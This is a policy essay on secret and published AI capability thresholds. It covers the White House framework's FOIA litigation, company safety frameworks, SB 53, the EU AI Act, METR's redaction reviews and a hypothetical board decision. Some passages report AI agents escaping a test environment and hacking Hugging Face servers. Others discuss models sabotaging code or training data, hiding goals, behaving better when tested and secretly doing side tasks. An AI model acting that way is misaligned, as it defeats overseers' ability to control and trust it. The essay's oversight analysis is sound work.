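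OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The chipmaker Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that an official said the administration was talking to "many more" firms than the three leading labs, but uninvited companies did not learn what was in the document.

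Some of the classified framework leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a 30-day review by officials from several parts of the administration, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Citing Axios's reporting, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) adds that the framework applies to closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and doesn't seem to define either phrase clearly. The framework left out models that anyone can download, though a day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding them.

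On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that security may justify withholding some parts, but argues that the government must disclose the standards, requirements and structure. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

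### The suit for the documents

On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the framework's legal authority. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order also created. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

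The White House Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. No agency had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington. The group asked the judge to order the documents released by the end of the month, because developers release new models every few weeks and each one would go through the secret review before the public could comment on the rules.

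The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the parties reached an agreement in September. On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. It did provide a *Vaughn* index, a list that the government produces in such suits to identify each withheld record and justify withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

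| Records withheld | Dates in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with legal discussion | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying approved trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. Here the government cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president.

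It is hard to reconcile withholding the framework under Exemption 1 with the official's treatment of it as unclassified in August. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, someone may have classified the document later, or a few passages may refer to the secret threshold. The last explanation would justify blacking out those passages but not obviously all seven pages. Exemption 5 does not easily apply to a finished document that officials have shown to companies, and the working-law doctrine may narrow the exemption further. The 2015 law mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. A judge who read the pages privately might still find good reasons to withhold them.

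The index also shows that officials drew the trusted partners from the labs' confidential customer lists and were still writing to labs about approved partners in mid-September. The legal authority the government cited for the framework was a draft order from nine days before the president signed the final one. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none appears to have followed.

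### Why the usual duties may not apply

An information suit can obtain only documents that exist. If nobody wrote down why the threshold was set where it is, Protect Democracy could win and still not get a rationale. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to write one for an ordinary rule, but this threshold falls into several gaps in the Act.

The first concerns the president, who issued the order. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, so the Act doesn't require him to explain an order or allow courts to review one for arbitrariness. This exempts the order but not the threshold, because the NSA is an agency.

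The threshold probably avoids the Act's requirements in other ways too. The Act's rule-making section doesn't apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, and a threshold that a military intelligence agency sets for cyber weapons arguably does. The section also doesn't require a comment period for general statements of policy, and a threshold for a voluntary programme is roughly that. Neither exception by itself removes arbitrary-and-capricious review, but a challenger normally has to point to a final decision with legal consequences, and a designation under a voluntary framework officially has none. The order also contains a routine clause saying that it creates no right enforceable against the government, though this doesn't block suits under other laws, such as the suit for the documents.

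The restrictions on Anthropic fall under a broader exemption. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from both the rule-making and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce can therefore send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It usually keeps these letters private, according to Just Security. Congress does require the president to notify two of its committees and give reasons before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them.

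Because of the exemption, Commerce did not have to explain a reversal of its own advice. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it had advised that using software remotely is not an export. Its letter to Anthropic treated remote use of a model as an export. Under *FCC v. Fox*, an agency without the exemption would have had to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The need for reasons would have been greater because, according to Mayer Brown, companies had relied widely on the opinions. People can still ask a court whether Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada did so on 23 June. The court could rule for that customer without learning whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

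These exemptions exist for good reasons. If Commerce had to invite comments before blocking a shipment of chips, the buyer would know to get them before the block took effect. The government also can't hold a public consultation before conducting diplomacy or moving troops. But the exemptions depend on the subject of a decision and little on how many people in the US it affects. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been using the model it withdrew.

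### Whether the framework is really voluntary

Most of the legal argument above assumes that developers are free to refuse, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes. Ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing, the government forced Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The paper argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

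Some evidence points the other way. Axios reports that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. Commerce acted under export law, which predates the framework and doesn't depend on it. A company might also want the government to test a dangerous model before it goes on sale, if only to share the blame should something go wrong.

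The only public example of what happens to a developer that refuses is Anthropic, which by Sacks's account rejected a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and then received a compulsory order. One case from before the framework existed can't establish a policy. But any lawyer advising a developer would mention it, and the government has not publicly promised to respond differently next time. The framework therefore seems to work much like licensing for the few companies at the frontier, even if nobody intended that.

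This creates an accountability problem. A government that openly required licences would need a statute, as Just Security points out, and Congress would probably have attached procedures to it. A request that companies are afraid to refuse can have much the same effect without a statute or a published reason. A company that complies also has little to challenge in court, because its compliance was officially voluntary.

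### What secrecy protects

The Daily Signal reports that the government has defended the secrecy by citing national security and ongoing changes to the framework. Those reasons are much stronger for some of the withheld material than for the rest.

The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the threshold and the tests behind it. A benchmark for hacking ability may contain unfixed software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the scores would no longer measure its ability. A foreign intelligence service that knew the threshold would learn what the United States considers dangerous and perhaps what it can't yet defend against. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposes hiding the framework, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

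Still, some developers will probably learn more about the secret threshold than others. Each time a large developer asks whether a model is covered, it learns a little more about where the threshold is. After several releases, the leading labs may know roughly where it is, while a start-up with one model knows nothing. The coalition raises a similar worry that the framework could entrench the largest companies.

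The case for withholding the evidence behind the June order was also strong, at least at first. If someone has found a way to make a widely used model produce working attacks, publishing it before the company fixes the flaw would be reckless. A comment period would have lasted longer than the emergency. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, thinks the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. The five senators and the Center for American Progress acknowledge that the government may have had legitimate grounds.

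Events in July supported the view that such models are dangerous. During testing at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. Protect Democracy cites these reports as proof that detailed disclosure can be both prompt and useful. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was describing an attack that was over, while the government might have been describing a weakness that other models shared. Still, it suggests that officials could have said more after 30 June, such as whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything that GPT-5.5 did not.

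The outcomes are which models the NSA director has designated, whether a review has delayed any of them, and who received early access. The government has a serious argument for withholding the names of those who received early access. According to Anthropic, the second June letter restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Attackers could use a published list to learn which hospitals or utilities have a powerful tool for finding their own weaknesses, and to infer which don't. The labs also gave officials their customer lists in confidence.

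Critics reply that secret access invites favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that gives its own party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other party's. That example is hypothetical, but some evidence supports the worry about retaliation. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 28 August a federal judge called the government's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling doesn't show that the June order was also retaliation, but it makes it less reasonable to ask the public to assume good faith. Naming the partners could help attackers, but that hardly explains why the criteria for choosing them are secret.

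The argument for withholding the framework itself is the weakest. Some details, such as how a developer must store a model during the review, might help a thief. Officials may also want to correct a new process before people treat the first version as settled. But agencies routinely publish and revise drafts, and the companies under review already have the text. Chilson sees "no good reason to hide how the program works." Members of Congress who are drafting their own AI legislation also need to know how it works, and one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, has criticised the White House for blocking the framework's release.

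## What companies, states and the EU publish about AI capability lines

AI developers had been publishing their own capability lines for almost three years when the White House ordered a classified one. Anthropic started in September 2023. The lines appear in documents usually called safety frameworks, in which each company sets its own lines and judges whether its models have reached them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

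### Three companies' lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its line for automated AI research more exactly than its other lines. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also treats the line as crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. The earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work.

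Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve that, so the line is harder to reach than it may sound.

Anthropic says it watches AI research in particular because faster research could bring on every other danger sooner, and because progress in AI is easier to assess than progress in fields such as energy or robotics. But the table that sets the line gives no reason for choosing double rather than one and a half times.

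Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed the capability line. The evidence has become harder to interpret. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the line, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They pass on staff feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish that feedback, so the trustees may see an employee's dissent that the public doesn't.

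OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas. A model reaches the "High" threshold in this area if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. These criteria do more to explain why biology is on the list than to explain how much help counts as "meaningful".

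In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the line and described the safeguards it was adding. The next month it treated its ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much. This was a second-order reason in Vermeule's sense. OpenAI could not tell which side of the line the model was on, so it chose the cautious side and said so. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In its reports on its models, OpenAI normally gives the group's conclusion but doesn't say how its members divided.

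Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1. The September 2025 wording set the first biological line at the point where a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company says it identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the least ability the model would need to do so. Its tests give an early warning, and staff then make a broader assessment that includes an explicit judgment on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April update but finds its governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

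Without the companies' data, outsiders can't check whether any of these lines has been crossed. They can at least argue about a number, such as double the pace, but words like "severe" and "meaningful" leave the companies a lot of room for interpretation.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a capability line is in the right place, because the company hasn't said what the line is supposed to achieve. The scores measure the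 companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they predate the 2026 rewrites.

### What the law lets companies withhold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made part of this practice compulsory when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

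The company also has to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy came with a substantial justification. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace, though it added that this situation had not yet arisen. Critics can dispute the prediction, but the company acknowledged the change and gave a reason for it, which is roughly what *FCC v. Fox* requires of an agency.

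SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody outside the company routinely receives the unredacted text, so keeping it is useful mainly if the Attorney General investigates.

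Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its redaction rules closely follow California's, including the five-year retention period for unredacted information. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could give New York an expert reviewer of their disclosures that California lacks.

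Under EU rules, officials receive much more information from AI companies than the public does. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable has allowed the Commission to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model that poses "systemic risk". The signatory may omit from the model report only what national security law forbids it to share.

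In that report the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions this justification would fail, and how it reached the decision to proceed. Few of the bodies discussed so far have had to state in advance what would prove them wrong. But the public gets only a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

| | Grounds for withholding | What the company must say about it | Who else sees the full text | How long the company keeps it |
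|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The character of each redaction and its justification | Nobody routinely | Five years |
| EU code of practice | Protecting safeguards, sensitive commercial information | Nothing specific | The AI Office | At least ten years |
| Anthropic's policy | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, possibly others | That each redaction exists, usually with a brief reason | At least 200 employees, sometimes outside reviewers | No stated period |

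I prefer the European arrangement if the AI Office has enough specialists to read the reports critically, and the Californian one if it doesn't. Under the Californian one, outsiders can at least see what kind of information is missing and ask for it.

These laws may not enforce the companies' best-known documents. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for California's law and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further. A company that broke a promise made only in the more ambitious document might therefore face criticism but no penalty.

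### A line that outsiders can estimate

The EU also has a line of its own. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform. Engineers often estimate the total like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

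Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25, operations, which is just over the 10^25 line. Anyone who knows those two figures can do the calculation, and publishing it gives an attacker nothing useful.

Training computation only approximates a model's ability. The Act's preamble defends the measure as one of the relevant approximations when the law was passed, and says that officials should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The preamble doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^25 rather than 10^24. In December 2023 the Commission said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore reflected the most advanced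 models of 2023 rather than a level at which someone had found models to be dangerous.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it makes under power that the Parliament and the Council gave it. Either of them can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is delegated rule-setting in the full sense, and Article 296 requires the Commission to state its reasons, though after *Weiss* a general explanation would probably be enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and a company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. These exceptions make a crude threshold easier to defend because they allow for evidence that it doesn't capture.

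### An outside check on five redactions

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer that had seen the full text, checked the redactions in unusual detail. Anthropic's report had concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would, on its own initiative, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

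METR received the 3 March version, including five passages withheld from the public. It also saw a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

METR asked how much text Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced those reasons against the public's interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement between them. METR broadly accepted Anthropic's claim that four of the redactions protected intellectual property, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It thought the fifth, labelled "public safety", also protected the company's operational security. In METR's view, publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling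 the public much more about the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with fairly little downside.

METR was more critical of the reasoning. It rated 15 of the report's claims, agreeing with ten, mostly agreeing with four and remaining uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It found significant problems in the analysis for seven of the 15. METR worried that the model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. It was also concerned that Anthropic's main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees.

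METR accepted the overall conclusion but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it released the model.

The review also shows that a report can leave out a lot without redacting it. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, on whether the model could secretly carry out a second task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill and slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught. The risk report contained none of this, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it. A check on redactions covers only what a company wrote down and then removed, so it misses anything the company never wrote down. Judge Tatel noticed much the same gap in the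 power-line case.

### When the hidden evidence mattered

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR found the published evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. Anthropic had, for instance, counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A court applying *State Farm* would have sent back a rule justified this way, even if the rule itself was sensible.

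Companies' power over their reviewers has varied. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the August report. It did neither, but the reviewers had only the internal report to work from. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which any participating company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR said the pilot was not designed for robust accountability. Readers of a favourable review should want to know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

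Some of what Anthropic discloses is unflattering. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). Recent incidents in cybersecurity tests prompted the change, although the company thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

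On 5 November METR published two documents on automated research, after what it described as unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

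Anthropic's line is double the earlier pace, and METR's central estimate was almost exactly that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The range is wide enough that a reasonable person could disagree, and Anthropic's policy may use a different baseline from METR's.

The public can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, since publishing the methods might speed up the process the line is meant to catch, but a company protecting its lead would say the same. Under new terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not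 discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But in *A. and Others* the suspects won when the government hid the step on which its case depended, and here most of the important evidence was hidden.

Anthropic's rules for outside review have a related weakness. A full review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is over the automated-research line. If Anthropic decides that a borderline model is below the line, no outside reviewer has to check that decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic has so far invited more scrutiny than its policy requires.

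Two weeks after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in a public essay. METR's findings may have influenced him, but the timing alone can't establish that.

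### A standard for reporting dangerous tests

Most readers will never have METR's access and need to be able to judge the public report by itself. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for this in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM, as they call it, covers reports of chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to explain:

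- which threat a test bears on, and what result would cause concern
- how they built and graded the test
- how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability
- what the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people or earlier models did on the same test
- how the results led to the conclusion

Suppose a company reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. That score is alarming if experts average 30%, but much less so if they average 95%. It also means little if the model refused a third of the questions because its safeguards were on. A company can usually report these facts without publishing any of the questions. STREAM's three-page template keeps the effort modest, but STREAM is voluntary, and a company can complete the template well and still have chosen a bad test.

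### Do private companies owe the public reasons?

The theories of legitimacy discussed earlier mostly start from public power, and Anthropic had not been delegated any in 2023. A company that refuses to sell a product, or sells it with restrictions, doesn't normally have to explain itself. There is also a practical objection that if publishing a line exposes a company to demands for justification and to penalties for breaking its word, its lawyers will recommend a vaguer line.

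However, the people endangered by a badly placed capability line are mostly not the company's customers. Someone who might die in an engineered epidemic can't protect themselves by switching to a more careful developer. Their position is much like that of someone breathing soot under a limit they had no part in choosing. Daniels and Sabin first developed their conditions for a fair process for private American health insurers, which, like AI companies, had no democratic mandate. The insurers' decisions were a public matter because they affected people who could not easily go elsewhere.

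California's SB 53 strengthens the case. It defines a catastrophe, roughly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it leaves each company to decide how likely a catastrophe may be before the company must act, then penalises the company if it doesn't follow its own framework. Each rule binds only the company that wrote it, so this isn't quite delegated rule-setting. Still, the legislature has relied on the company's judgment where it could have used its own, and I think the company therefore owes the public an explanation much like an agency's. Tucker would presumably add that the legislature should have decided how much risk is acceptable.

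Anthropic accepts at least part of the duty to give reasons. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), president Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work." Anthropic's scaling policy goes further and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever its board agrees.

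Neither the companies' frameworks nor these laws require a developer to answer its critics in writing, which EPA had to do for soot. After criticising the February report, METR expected Anthropic to publish a corrected version. A virologist who found the same kind of mistake but had no agreement with the company would have no right to a reply.

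## How to justify an AI capability line without publishing the dangerous evidence

A regulator that set an AI capability line could give that virologist far more grounds to dispute it than companies do now, without helping an attacker. To dispute a line, people mainly need to know what harm the regulator fears, how it measured the danger, where it drew the line and which kind of mistake it would rather make, and none of that is dangerous. The dangerous evidence is usually limited to material such as the test tasks, the model's answers and intelligence about who might misuse the model.

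Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that regulators of drugs, vehicles and pollution all use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually examine. A body that sets AI capability lines could do roughly the same if it split its reasons into layers and decided who may read each layer.

### Reasons in layers

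The public statement carries most of the argument. It should cover:

- the harm the body fears
- what the test measures, and why that bears on the harm
- the threshold, and why it isn't higher or lower
- how the test worked, including who took part and what help they had
- the totals from every trial, including the awkward ones
- how uncertain the result is
- which mistake the body would rather make, and why

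Companies that follow the STREAM reporting standard already publish much of this about their tests. A regulator also has to defend its threshold and its choice of which kind of mistake to risk. The uncertainty needs particular care because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and uncertainty in the results often goes unreported.

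Cleared reviewers get a fuller file with the tasks, the answers, the grading and any classified assessment. They then publish a verdict, in their own words, on four questions the public can't settle: whether the tasks represent the danger, whether the graders marked the answers correctly, whether anything in the file contradicts the public statement, and whether the body could have published more. METR answered the last question for Anthropic's redactions. The body may strike a hazardous detail from the verdict, but the reviewers should be free to report that it did. They also need to keep their notes where the body can't remove them. In January, government staff removed a special advocate's papers.

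The complete file goes into a sealed record with a release date. On that date, the body can publish whatever has become harmless, such as an old intelligence estimate. If any instructions are still dangerous, someone outside the body should be required to review them again and publish a decision on whether to keep them sealed.

A cryptographic hash lets readers check, even ten years later, whether anyone has altered the sealed file. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The body publishes the hash on the day of its decision. When it opens the file, anyone can run the program and compare the result with the published hash.

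If the secret is short, the body has to add a long random string to the sealed file before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could find the secret by trying every possibility. If the file held only a whole number from 1 to 100, for example, the outsider could calculate all hundred fingerprints and see which one matched.

A fingerprint can't show whether the body falsified the file before sealing it, or stop anyone from destroying it later. A second copy with the legislature's auditor would guard against destruction. The body should also publish a fingerprint of its test plan before the first trial, so that it can't quietly move the line or drop a trial after seeing the results.

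Members of the body should also sign their votes and publish their dissents, as some central bankers do. For each item it withholds, the body should name the type of document, the ground for withholding it and the official who decided. SB 53 already requires something similar of companies. The body should list "classified" and "hazardous" as separate grounds, not combine them as "security", because officials can declassify a document but can't make hazardous information safe.

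### A hypothetical trial

In this invented example, a five-member Capability Board worries that AI models will help untrained people make a biological weapon. It sets its line at a gain of 15 percentage points in the share of novices who succeed at a set of withheld tasks. A laboratory recruits 120 novices and randomly assigns half to work with the internet alone and half to work with both the internet and the model. Twelve succeed in the first group and 24 in the second.

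gain = 24/60 − 12/60 = 40% − 20% = 20 points

With so few people, luck could easily have shifted this figure. The usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.16, or 16 points

The interval therefore runs from about 4 to 36 points. If the laboratory repeated the trial many times with new novices, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gain.

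The model very probably helps, since zero is outside the interval. But 15 is well inside it, so whether the model has crossed the line depends on the Board's rule. If the Board uses the best estimate, the model has crossed, because 20 is more than 15. If the Board requires confidence that the gain is above the line, the model hasn't crossed, because the gain could be as low as 4. If it requires confidence that the gain is below the line before letting a model through, the model has crossed, because the gain could be as high as 36.

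Each of these rules trades false alarms against misses. Someone with no prior view of the size of the gain could read the result as a roughly 73% chance that the true gain exceeds 15 points. For that person, treating the model as over the line is the better choice unless a false alarm is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a miss (0.73 ÷ 0.27). The trial can't determine how bad each mistake is, because that depends on how one weighs months of delay for legitimate users against a somewhat higher chance of an epidemic.

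A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but the laboratory would need about 615 people in each group to put the lower end of an interval around a 20-point gain just above 15 points. That is ten times as many people as it had.

### The Board's reasons and a dissent

The Board's public statement might read like this:

> We find that Model X has crossed our line for biological assistance, so its developer must add safeguards before release. We fear that an untrained person could use a model to make a biological weapon. We can't test that directly, so we measure how many more novices succeed with the model at tasks that stand in for separate stages of the work. Our line is a gain of 15 percentage points, or three more successes for every 20 people who try. We didn't set it lower because models that anyone can download already give a gain of about 10 points, and restricting a new model can't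 undo that. We rejected a line of 20 because our participants had two days, and a determined person could take months. In June, 12 of 60 novices succeeded without the model and 24 of 60 with it. The gain was 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 36, so the true gain may be below our line. When the evidence is this uncertain, we would rather restrict a safe model than release a dangerous one, because we can lift safeguards in a week but nobody can take back what people have learned from a model. We will reverse this decision if a larger trial gives a best estimate below 15. A March trial of the same model found a gain of only 5 points, with 12 successes without the model and 15 with it. We gave that trial no weight because the model's existing safeguards were on and it refused many requests. We are withholding the tasks and the model's answers because they are hazardous, the participants'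 names because they are private, and one intelligence assessment because it is classified. We will publish the assessment in 2031, and outside reviewers will reconsider the hazardous items that year. Three reviewers have read everything, and we attach their verdict, along with fingerprints of the full file and our test plan. Aldous, Brandt and Costa voted for this decision, and Dunne and Ekberg voted against it.

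Dunne's dissent, which Ekberg joins, might be shorter:

> I share my colleagues' fear and their preference for caution, but they have left out half the evidence. In the March trial, participants got useful answers to most of their questions. Across both trials, 24 of 120 novices succeeded without the model and 39 of 120 with it, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, which is below our line. My colleagues decided to ignore the March trial only after seeing its result. They also don't mention that the safeguards will shut out vaccine researchers for months. I would have ordered a larger trial first.

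### What an outsider could do with them

An outsider can check the arithmetic on both sides. Dunne's figure of 12.5 points is correct, but the interval around it runs from roughly 1.5 to 23.5, which also contains 15. The dissent therefore shows that the best estimate depends on whether the March trial is counted, but not that the model is below the line.

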